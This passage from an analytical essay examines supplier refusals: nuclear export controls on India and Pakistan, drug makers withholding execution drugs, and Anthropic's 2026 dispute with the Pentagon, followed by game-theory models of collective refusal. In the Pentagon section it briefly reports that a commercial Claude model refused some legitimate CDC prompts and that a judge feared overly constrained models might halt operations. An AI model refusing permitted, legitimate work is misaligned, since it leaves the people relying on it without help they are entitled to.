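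By then the United States had changed its policy towards India and wanted the group to do the same. In September 2008 the members exempted India from the full-scope rule. The exemption (Nonproarchive, *India NSG Exemption*, 2008) allows sales to safeguarded civil facilities and refers to India's promises, including stricter controls on its own exports. India did not have to give up its weapons. In February 2009 Russia signed a $700 million contract that included fuel for Tarapur, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian industry celebrates at home and away*.

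| Supplier | Deliveries | Terms | What ended or changed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Until 1980 | 1963 agreement, safeguards on Tarapur | 1978 law requiring full-scope safeguards |
| France | 1983–1993 | Same agreement and safeguards | Agreement expired, France had joined the NPT |
| China | 1990s | Safeguards on Tarapur, outside the suppliers' group | Russia took over in 2001 |
| Russia | 2001, and again from 2006 | Safeguards on Tarapur, with the safety clause in 2006 | Stopped in 2004, then the 2008 exemption |
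| Russia | Under the 2009 contract | Group's exemption for India | – |

India had trouble getting its fuel. Two and a half years passed between the last American shipment and the first French one, and in 1982 a member of parliament said Tarapur was running at only 40 to 50 per cent of capacity. But each time a supplier withdrew, another eventually replaced it.

Every replacement supplier accepted safeguards on Tarapur without obtaining them on all of India's facilities. The weakest-link rule therefore applied to the conditions of sale as well as to the sale itself. India had to accept only the conditions set by the least demanding supplier able to provide the fuel. This is weaker evidence about the group's restraint on enrichment and reprocessing plants, because reactor fuel was never the main thing the group tried to withhold, and India already had another source of plutonium.

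### Parts for Pakistan

The United States also pressed France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Meanwhile, Pakistan was building an enrichment plant with components bought from firms in Europe and elsewhere. The plant used gas centrifuges, which spin at great speed to separate the two forms of uranium. Centrifuges need inverters, which control the electricity supply to their motors. Factories use inverters for many other purposes, so the suppliers had left them off their list. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan was trying to buy inverters.

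The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not control such dual-use goods until 1992, and by then Pakistan could build a bomb. The group's members had concentrated on controlling exports of complete plants, which few countries could provide, while Pakistan had turned to parts that many firms could make.

Gheorghe's figures exclude this trade because they count only complete facilities. Some of the fall in recorded transfers after 1975 may therefore reflect a move from buying plants to buying parts. She also treats each country as a single supplier, reasoning that firms need their government's approval to export. That assumption does not always hold, since the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg got approval with false papers.

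Pakistan later became a supplier itself and passed centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. Its government blamed Khan and other private individuals, an account many experts doubt. Gheorghe considers these two buyers exceptions that show how few states dared to deal with a supplier outside the group. That is fair, but one such supplier was still enough for a state willing to accept isolation. She probably overstates Pakistan's role in North Korea's bomb. North Korea's first test, in 2006, almost certainly used plutonium from its own reactor, and refusing to supply the material does not stop a state that can make it.

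### Who wanted to sell, and who wanted to buy

Gheorghe assumes that suppliers mainly want market share. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds little sign of economic motives in a dataset of sensitive nuclear transfers. He argues that nuclear weapons do most harm to states strong enough to use force against the country that gets them, because those states lose that option. A state is therefore more likely to give nuclear help to a country it could not attack anyway, or to one that shares an enemy with it. China's help to Pakistan fits this argument well, since both regarded India as an enemy.

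If he is right, most exporters had strategic reasons to refuse most buyers, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly reassured each of them that the others would refuse too. But France gave up a planned sale to South Korea in return for compensation, which suggests that money mattered too. A cancelled sale counts as no help in a dataset of transfers, so the dataset can miss suppliers that were willing to sell until someone stopped them.

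Money seems to have mattered more in ordinary nuclear trade. *The Indian-Russian Light Water Reactor Deal* (Moody, 1997) describes how Russia justified selling India two large power reactors after 1992. The full-scope rule did not apply to older contracts, so Russia relied on a Soviet agreement from 1988, though it admitted that the technology was newer than the agreement had promised. Russia's atomic energy minister said openly that the country would use its export earnings to repay debts.

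Other researchers stress demand. The political scientist Scott Sagan, for example, explains the pursuit of nuclear weapons by security fears, domestic politics and the wish for prestige. Gheorghe sets such motives aside, but they affect how much her totals can show. She counts 12 states that, between 1975 and 1980, were hedgers or were seeking a bomb or the ability to build one. In her count, only Saudi Arabia was still trying to become a hedger by 2014. Some of the 12 may simply have lost interest. Refusal by suppliers cannot explain why South Africa dismantled bombs it already had.

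Suppose that two of 12 states interested in a bomb eventually build one. Six may have kept trying, but only two of those could get the technology. Or only two may have kept trying, and both could get it. The number of new nuclear states is the same, but suppliers' restraint made a large difference in the first case and none in the second.

The two explanations also overlap, because a government may lose interest in a bomb once it learns that it cannot buy the equipment. South Korea gave up its plans for good by 1981, after its scientists found that their own laboratory could not produce enough material. The small number of nuclear-armed states therefore proves little by itself about supplier restraint. South Korea's failed attempt to buy a plant is much better evidence, because its government chose a particular plant and found a seller, but lost the deal under American pressure.

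In *Article Review 136*, Early (2020) offers two other explanations for the pattern. The NPT and later agreements, including regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and a 2004 United Nations resolution requiring export controls, may have discouraged both buyers and sellers, whatever the balance of power. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test that some technology was too dangerous to share. Because the test happened just as relations between the superpowers improved, we cannot tell from the timing whether the test or the improved relations mattered more. The superpowers had agreed on the NPT in 1968, during what Gheorghe classifies as the period of intense rivalry.

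The explanations differ more clearly about the future. Gheorghe expects growing rivalry among the United States, China and Russia to weaken the cartel, and nuclear weapons to spread faster. She already saw signs of this in 2019, when China was supplying reactors to Pakistan despite the group's rules and Saudi Arabia was negotiating with several countries for power reactors and enrichment technology. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, adds that the United States is losing its dominance of nuclear exports, and with it much of its influence over other suppliers' terms.

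Early thinks that a sharp rise in enrichment and reprocessing transfers over the 10 to 20 years after his review would confirm her theory. If suppliers have instead learned from experience, they should keep refusing to sell such plants even when the great powers no longer cooperate.

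## Private firms that refused a government: execution drugs and the Pentagon's AI

In most of the refusals described so far, governments decided what their countries' firms could sell abroad. Firms have also chosen to refuse governments, including their own. Since 2011 almost every company that makes drugs suitable for executions has tried to keep them out of American prisons. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, and the military replaced them with competitors' models.

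### The drug makers withdraw

American states carry out most executions by lethal injection. Until 2010 nearly all of them used the same three drugs: sodium thiopental to anaesthetise the prisoner, pancuronium bromide to paralyse the muscles, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Only one company, Hospira, had approval to make thiopental for the American market, so the method depended on a single supplier.

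Hospira ran short of thiopental in 2010 because of trouble with an ingredient, and several states postponed executions. The company planned to resume production at its plant near Milan, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in an execution. Hospira could not give one because it sold through wholesalers. In January 2011 it abandoned the drug, so hospitals also lost an anaesthetic.

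Some states had meanwhile bought thiopental from Dream Pharma, a wholesaler that worked from the back of a London driving school. Britain banned such exports in November 2010, and Nebraska found a seller in India. In 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American regulators had to stop imports of unapproved thiopental. That ruling restricted supply more than the British ban did, because it applied to sellers in every country. A state prison has to obey federal import law, so fewer suppliers can sell to it than to a sovereign government.

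The states switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. The Danish company Lundbeck sold the only approved injectable version, and in July 2011 it began to supply the drug only to customers who promised not to resell it. In December 2011 the European Union began requiring a licence for exports of thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs, so that national authorities could stop any shipment likely to be used in an execution.

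European rules also meant that officials risked losing more than execution drugs. In October 2013 Missouri was about to execute a prisoner with propofol, the most widely used anaesthetic in American hospitals. Most of the supply came from Europe, and if the European Union had responded by restricting it, hospitals across the country would have run short. The governor called off the execution, and Missouri chose a different drug.

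Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced controls in May 2016 on seven drugs that states used or might use in executions. It would sell them only to selected wholesalers and direct buyers, who had to promise not to resell them to prisons, and it would monitor where they went. By then, about 25 American and European companies had adopted some restrictions. Reprieve, a legal charity that had campaigned for such restrictions, said that every approved manufacturer of a potential execution drug now blocked its sale for use in executions.

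By the earlier calculations, at least one of so many companies should have sold the drugs openly. None did, probably because the sale was worth so little. A lethal dose of pentobarbital is about 5 grams, and in 2011 the drugs for one execution in Texas cost $83 with thiopental and $1,287 after the switch to pentobarbital. A company that sold them openly risked trouble with investors, European regulators and the doctors who bought its other products. When a contract earns almost nothing and the buyer cannot retaliate, unlike in the supplier game, a supplier with even a mild objection refuses whatever the others do, so the drug companies didn't need to trust one another.

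### Pharmacies, secrecy and nitrogen

The small doses also helped the states, because one pharmacist could make enough for a year of executions without a factory. Compounding pharmacies mix drugs to order, usually for patients who cannot take the standard product, and do not need federal approval for each drug. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in October 2012, and Texas and Missouri did so in 2013.

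A trade group estimated at about that time that some 3,000 American pharmacies compounded sterile drugs. If each of them could make pentobarbital and independently refused with a probability of 0.999, all 3,000 would refuse only about 5 per cent of the time. Many pharmacies could not get the raw ingredient, so the number of capable suppliers was much smaller, but the states needed only one.

Publicity could still drive that one supplier away. In October 2013 a pharmacy near Houston discovered that the public knew it had supplied Texas, and asked for its pentobarbital back, but Texas kept it. In February 2014 a pharmacy in Tulsa settled a prisoner's lawsuit by agreeing not to supply his execution in Missouri. Two days later Missouri said it had another supplier, and executed him on schedule the following week.

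States responded with laws that kept suppliers' names secret. Earlier, secrecy helped sellers because other suppliers could not detect a sale and respond to it. Here it also removed the main deterrent to selling, the risk that customers and campaigners would find out. In March 2015 the American Pharmacists Association and the main association of compounding pharmacists discouraged members from taking part in executions, but neither could easily pressure a member it could not identify.

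South Carolina offers the best evidence that secrecy mattered. It carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024, and officials reported more than 1,300 contacts in search of drugs. The state passed a secrecy law in May 2023 and had pentobarbital by that September. But it also switched from three drugs to one at about the same time, which made its task easier, so the law may not be the only reason it succeeded.

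A manufacturer's restrictions also depend on every wholesaler that handles its products. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of buying the paralysing drug vecuronium bromide without saying it was for executions. McKesson refunded the money and asked for the drug back, but Arkansas kept it.

Several states that could not get the usual anaesthetics used midazolam, a sedative that many doctors consider unsuitable for executions. In 2014 Clayton Lockett died in Oklahoma 43 minutes after his execution began, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona. The companies had meant to keep their products out of executions, but their refusal may have made these executions worse. Bernard Williams's chemist faced the same difficulty when he turned down a job that a keener colleague would take.

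States could also execute prisoners without drugs. Tennessee returned to the electric chair in 2018 and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. In January 2024 Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner by making him breathe pure nitrogen, and Louisiana followed in 2025. Three large gas companies said in 2024 that they would not supply nitrogen for executions. But air is 78 per cent nitrogen, and so many firms separate and sell it that a state could probably still get some even if most of them refused.

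### Fewer executions, and why

The table gives the number of executions in the United States in selected years.

| Year | Executions |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 |
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2016 | 20 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2025 | 47 |

Two thirds of the fall in executions between 1999 and 2016 had happened by 2010, before manufacturers began to restrict their drugs. Juries and prosecutors had already turned away from the death penalty. Courts imposed about 300 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s, but fewer than 50 a year from 2015 on. Several states abolished capital punishment, governors in others suspended it, and long appeals delayed many executions regardless of the drug supply. The pandemic reduced the figures for 2020 and 2021.

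Drug shortages had a clearer effect on timing in particular states, as in South Carolina's 13-year gap. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio repeatedly postponed executions, and the state carried out none between July 2018 and the end of 2025. He said companies might stop selling the state medicines for patients in its care if it used their drugs against their wishes. Shortages could also hurry executions. Arkansas scheduled eight within 11 days in April 2017 because its midazolam was about to expire, and carried out four.

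A state's willingness to execute people mattered at least as much as its supply of drugs. In 2025 Florida carried out 19 executions, its highest annual total in modern times, with drugs whose manufacturers object to that use. Nationwide, 39 of that year's 47 executions were by lethal injection, nine years after Pfizer was said to have closed the last open-market source of execution drugs.

The states paid far more for their drugs than they had in 2010. Arizona spent $1.5 million on pentobarbital in 2020, and Indiana's governor said in 2025 that a dose cost about $300,000. The expense and embarrassment could be reason enough to stop for a state that wanted few executions or whose governor had doubts about them. Texas never ran out for long, and the companies' refusals mainly changed where it bought the drug and how much it paid. Nearly all manufacturers refused, which delayed executions in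 some states and probably prevented others, but the states were still able to execute prisoners.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon had fewer possible suppliers than the prisons did, and much larger contracts to offer. In July 2025 it chose four American AI developers, Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, to help it apply their most advanced systems to national security. Each received a contract worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

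Anthropic's Claude, like its competitors' products, is a large language model, software that can write text and computer code, analyse documents and carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case that Anthropic brought.

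Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see what the military asked Claude to do.

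In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the whole department. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, so any other supplier would face the same demand.

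Anthropic objected to surveillance, arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. In a public statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of records of people's movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records, far more than a person could look through, into profiles of individuals. He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough given the harm a mistake could cause.

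Pentagon officials argued that Congress, the courts and the military's own rules already determine what is lawful, and that a private company should have no veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic suggested officials could call the company for permission to make an exception. A military commander would understandably dislike such an arrangement. Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

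On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's other partners, or use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

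Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that depended on them six months to stop. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, both meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that a judge in San Francisco had temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and that the government had appealed. The other designation stayed in force because on 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend it during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of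 War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in how the military obtains vital technology.

In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, gave her final ruling, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had warned in its memorandum that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Lin pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

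The Washington court, by contrast, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

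The majority's worry has some basis. Developers also train their models to decline certain requests, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version. But refusing a legitimate request, which is a nuisance in a laboratory, could lead to deaths in combat.

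On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

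After September, the government could not enforce its general ban or forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could exclude the company from its own contracts. Neither ruling could have made the Pentagon buy Claude. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its supplier, and Anthropic agreed. The courts were deciding how much the government could punish a firm for refusing, which affects how much refusing harms the firm but not whether the government finds another supplier.

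### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had no substitute ready on its classified systems on the day it banned Claude. In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

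Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that all the work on Maven, the military's main system for analysing battlefield data, had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The dispute had also ended the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil, which runs on unclassified computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

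The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report of 5 October cited by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but took about five weeks longer because of the number of systems that contained Claude.

The replacement took just over seven months from Trump's order, but the military kept using Claude until the other models were ready. India, by contrast, waited two and a half years for French fuel after the last American shipment because the United States had stopped supplying it. In the Pentagon's case, the buyer ended the trade. Anthropic was willing to continue on the existing terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

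It is hard to say whether the military is worse off with the new models. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. But he had a strong incentive to say so, and he may have been comparing new models with an old one, since a model does not change after the military installs it. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But the official blamed this on GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to other software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

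Other agencies evidently still valued Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon was therefore giving up something that parts of the government wanted, presumably because it cared more about the principle and about what other suppliers would learn from the dispute.

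### What the rivals agreed to

A few days before Anthropic's deadline, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. Google followed in April, according to the technology news outlet The Information. Most of the contracts are secret, so the table compares the terms as the companies or the press described them.

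| Company | General permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All uses its policy does not bar | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans | Not where law or policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance without suitable oversight | Not intended for use without suitable oversight |
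| xAI | All lawful uses | No limit made public | No limit made public |

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had found a better way to address them. It would run its models only on remote servers, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. This addresses a weakness in Anthropic's position, which gave it no means of checking that the military kept its promises. OpenAI added the wording on surveillance in early March, after heavy public criticism of the original deal, and said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

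The weapons clause gives up more, because it applies where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes much of that policy itself. Its current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. In a staff memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had announced as "safety theater". He had a motive to criticise a competitor, since he had lost the Pentagon as a customer that day, but he was right that a limit adds little if it repeats the buyer's own rules. Google's reported wording is weaker still, because its contract reportedly gives it no right to veto lawful operations.

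The Pentagon may also have wanted models that would decline fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a version of its models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not of what OpenAI accepted.

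In late February hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to stand with their rival Anthropic on both limits. The letter argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, and that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood, which is almost exactly the problem in a stag hunt. In March employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Management at both companies decided to sell although many staff wanted a refusal, whereas at Kongsberg sales staff had broken a refusal that their government supported.

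If xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, neither Google nor OpenAI was pivotal, and a promise between them could not have denied the military the two uses altogether. For that, the employees would have needed an agreement with xAI, whose staff did not organise the letter and whose management had raised no public objection. Google and OpenAI could still have reduced the quality of what the military got by leaving it with Grok alone. They might also have made the ban on Anthropic harder to justify, since the Pentagon could hardly have called three of its four chosen developers a danger to national security.

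### Permission and use

Replacing a model is different from obtaining the uses its maker refused. By October the Pentagon had several suppliers whose contracts allowed any lawful use, though it is unclear how much the qualifications in OpenAI's and Google's agreements limit this. At least one capable supplier therefore permitted lawful forms of both uses Anthropic had ruled out. Nothing made public by early December shows that the Pentagon used a replacement model for either. In February its spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

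If that is true, Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon nothing it wanted, and the quarrel was about authority. If it is false, the refusal denied the Pentagon what it wanted only briefly. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right because the work is classified, and Anthropic would not have known either if the military had kept Claude and broken the terms. A firm that refuses to sell at all can check what it has shipped, but one that sells and forbids certain uses has to rely on the buyer's honesty or on technical controls of the kind OpenAI says it has.

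Amodei argued that today's models, not only Claude, are too unreliable to direct autonomous weapons. If he is right, no supplier can provide the capability safely, whatever its contract allows. But the Pentagon might accept more risk than Anthropic would, especially in a war. The prisons that turned to midazolam also settled for a drug that experts advised against.

The refusal did disrupt the Pentagon, which had to rebuild systems during a war and missed its own deadline. Anthropic fared worse. Its contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and it told the court that the designation could lose it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business. A litigant has reason to choose a high figure, and the August ruling lifted the part of the ban that threatened its other customers. Even so, the penalty may have been several times the value of the contract, a far harsher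 ratio than in the supplier game. Other developers could see what had happened to Anthropic when they negotiated their own terms.

Anthropic may still have influenced those terms. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days, under public pressure that would hardly have existed if Anthropic had signed quietly. Drug companies influenced one another in a similar way, since each new restriction made it more awkward for the remaining manufacturers to have none. But a drug company that followed the others gave up a few thousand dollars, while an AI developer that followed Anthropic would have risked all its business with the federal government.

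The next refusal will probably give a developer less leverage. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer might fall behind its competitors. While Claude was the only model on the classified systems, Anthropic could at least delay the military by withdrawing it. With three suppliers in place, one supplier's withdrawal can cause a serious interruption only if the other two also withdraw. If each of the other two independently had a 30 per cent chance of joining, both would join 9 per cent of the time.

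## What can hold a refusal together, and what can break it

In the supplier game, a firm that refuses loses 1 to retaliation, and it gets the value of denial, v, only if all its rivals refuse too. A firm that sells earns 5 if it is the only seller and 2 otherwise. Anyone who wants a refusal to last has to change one of these payoffs, reduce the number of firms whose refusal matters, or stop the government from buying.

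The table shows the effects of some of these changes when they apply to every supplier. The middle column gives the lowest v at which refusing is as good as selling for a firm whose rivals all refuse. The last column gives how likely it must be that all rivals refuse for refusing to be as good as selling for a firm with v = 8.

| Change | Lowest v | Chance needed at v = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.60 |
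| Courts prevent retaliation | 5 | 0.40 |
| Refusers receive 2, but only if denial succeeds | 4 | 0.43 |
| Refusers receive 2 in any case | 4 | 0.20 |
| Sellers pay a fine of 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Agreement binds once everyone has signed | 3 | None |

A payment made only if the collective refusal succeeds is a weaker incentive for a supplier that doubts the others will refuse, because that supplier would receive nothing in the outcome it fears, where it refuses and a rival sells.

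### Paying the least willing supplier

Transfers raise what a supplier gets by refusing. Of the five suppliers that value denial at 40, 20, 12, 8 and 4, the last gets 3 by refusing and 5 by selling, so a transfer of slightly more than 2 would persuade it to refuse. The supplier that values denial at 40 could pay this alone and still be about 35 better off than if everyone sold.

The economist Simon Vicary made this point about weakest-link goods in 1990. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote him as saying that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors", and they work out when a donor gains by giving. Suppose two countries share a total wealth of 12, and each one's satisfaction is the wealth it keeps for itself times the amount of the public good. Each will spend at most half its wealth on the good, so the poorer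 country's spending sets the level. If the poorer country has 2, the level is 1. The richer one does best to give it another 2, which raises the level to 2 and the donor's satisfaction from 9 to 12. But if the poorer country starts with 4 or more, the richer one gains nothing by giving.

Vicary and Todd Sandler found in 2002 that cash can work better than help in kind when both countries are equally efficient at producing the good. Lei and colleagues compared the two forms of aid in an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand, most of them in pairs that could use only one form. Recipients could spend cash on anything, while help in kind went straight into their contribution. Theory predicted identical results, but cash did better when the partners began with 6.25 and 3.75 units, and help in kind did better when they began with 8.25 and 1.75. Donors who could choose preferred help in kind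 in both cases, even when it was not in their interest.

A firm cannot refuse on a rival's behalf, so help in kind has no exact counterpart here. The closest substitute is to buy the goods before the state can. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States bought tungsten ore in Portugal and Spain to keep it from Germany. The price rose several times over, miners dug more, and Germany still got substantial amounts until 1944.

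Payments also reward threats to defect. If all five suppliers refuse, their payoffs add up to 79. The other four must each keep at least 5 or they will sell, which leaves up to 59 for the least willing supplier. That supplier could demand anything from 2 to 56 on top of the 3 it already gets. The supplier that values denial at 8 would refuse for nothing, but it now has a reason to pretend that it values denial at 4. A flat payment to every supplier costs more but removes the reward for pretending, though it may still attract firms that never meant to sell.

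Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study which groups can sustain such payments when restraint is a matter of degree. Without payments, no agreement that raises the level of the good is stable, because the least interested member already has the level it prefers and leaves if the group goes higher. If members differ, payments always make at least one such agreement stable. Each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of what remains.

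Differences among the members matter a great deal. Suppose a member's payoff is bQ − q²/2, where q is its own restraint, Q is the lowest restraint in the group, and b is how much the member cares. Acting alone, it would want a restraint of b. The table compares two groups of five with the same average b.

| Values of b | Level without agreement | Level with full agreement | Total gain | Stable with payments |
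|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 6.4 | No |

If the one keen member of the first group leaves, nobody pays the others and the level falls back to 1, so that member stays. If a keen member of the second group leaves, it stops paying, but the other three keen members still pay the reluctant one enough to keep the level at 1.9. A keen member therefore loses almost nothing by leaving, and all four can see this. In an earlier draft, *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus call it a paradox that the groups most able to hold together gain least from doing so.

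A group of willing suppliers with one holdout looks like the second group. Sandler (2016), in *Strategic Aspects of Difficult Global Challenges*, similarly concludes that when poor countries need help with weakest-link goods, the countries able to help often wait for one another. In the earlier example, three of the five suppliers value denial enough to pay the 2 and still prefer refusing, but each would rather another supplier paid.

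### Agreements that start only when everyone has joined

A supplier that refuses while a rival sells gets −1. An agreement that takes effect only after every supplier has signed removes this risk. If one does not sign, the rest are free to sell and get 2 each. If all sign, each gets v − 1. A firm with v = 5 that signs therefore gets 4 if all the others sign and 2 if any does not. It gets 2 if it holds back, so it can sign without trusting the others.

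Once the agreement is in force, however, that firm could earn 5 by selling alone, so the agreement has to carry a penalty of more than 1 for a breach, and the others have to be able to detect the sale. Suppliers with v below 3 will not sign, which gives each of them a veto. A government can also retaliate against firms for signing, before the agreement protects them.

Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested a related arrangement in the laboratory. Players could set up an institution only if all of them agreed, and its decisions also had to be unanimous. Several standard theories predicted that this would lead players to the best equilibrium. Groups formed institutions and contributed more than groups without them, but fell short of the best outcome. Mistakes by players who are not fully rational best explain the results.

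An agreement that takes effect only once every named state has joined can be delayed for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and requires ratification by 44 named states. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it is still not in force. Most of the world has stopped testing anyway, which suggests that a conditional agreement can influence its signatories before it binds them.

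### Penalties on sellers abroad

A fine reduces the 5 and the 2 that sellers earn. If the fine is more than 6, even a supplier that cares nothing about denial does better by refusing. If the authorities catch only one sale in four, the fine has to be more than 24 to have the same effect.

Governments can fine their own firms, but the supplier most willing to sell is often abroad. *Secondary sanctions* penalise outsiders for dealing with the target, usually by threatening their access to the sanctioning country's market, banks or goods. Like payments, they work better on profit-seeking sellers than on political patrons, especially when the sellers have a lot of other business to lose.

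A powerful country can put this pressure on a foreign firm or on the firm's government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML as an example. To stop ASML's sales to China, the United States could threaten the company or press the Dutch government to control the company's exports.

In their model, a small country has two industries. One cannot produce anything without parts from a powerful country. The other uses those parts and equipment from a rival power. The equipment works better for each firm as more firms adopt it. The powerful country wants the second industry to give up the equipment, and threatens to withhold its parts.

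If the powerful country threatens firms separately to make them give up a rival's equipment, each considers only its own loss. But every firm that gives up the equipment makes it less useful to the rest, so they have less to lose by giving in too. The small country's government would be harder to persuade because it would count the damage to the whole industry. However, the powerful country can combine its threats when it deals with a government. Suppose telecoms firms would lose 10 by giving up the rival's equipment and only 6 by losing American parts, so threatening them alone fails. If carmakers in the same country would lose 20 without American parts, a threat to cut off the whole country puts 26 at stake, and the government does better to make the telecoms firms comply and lose 10.

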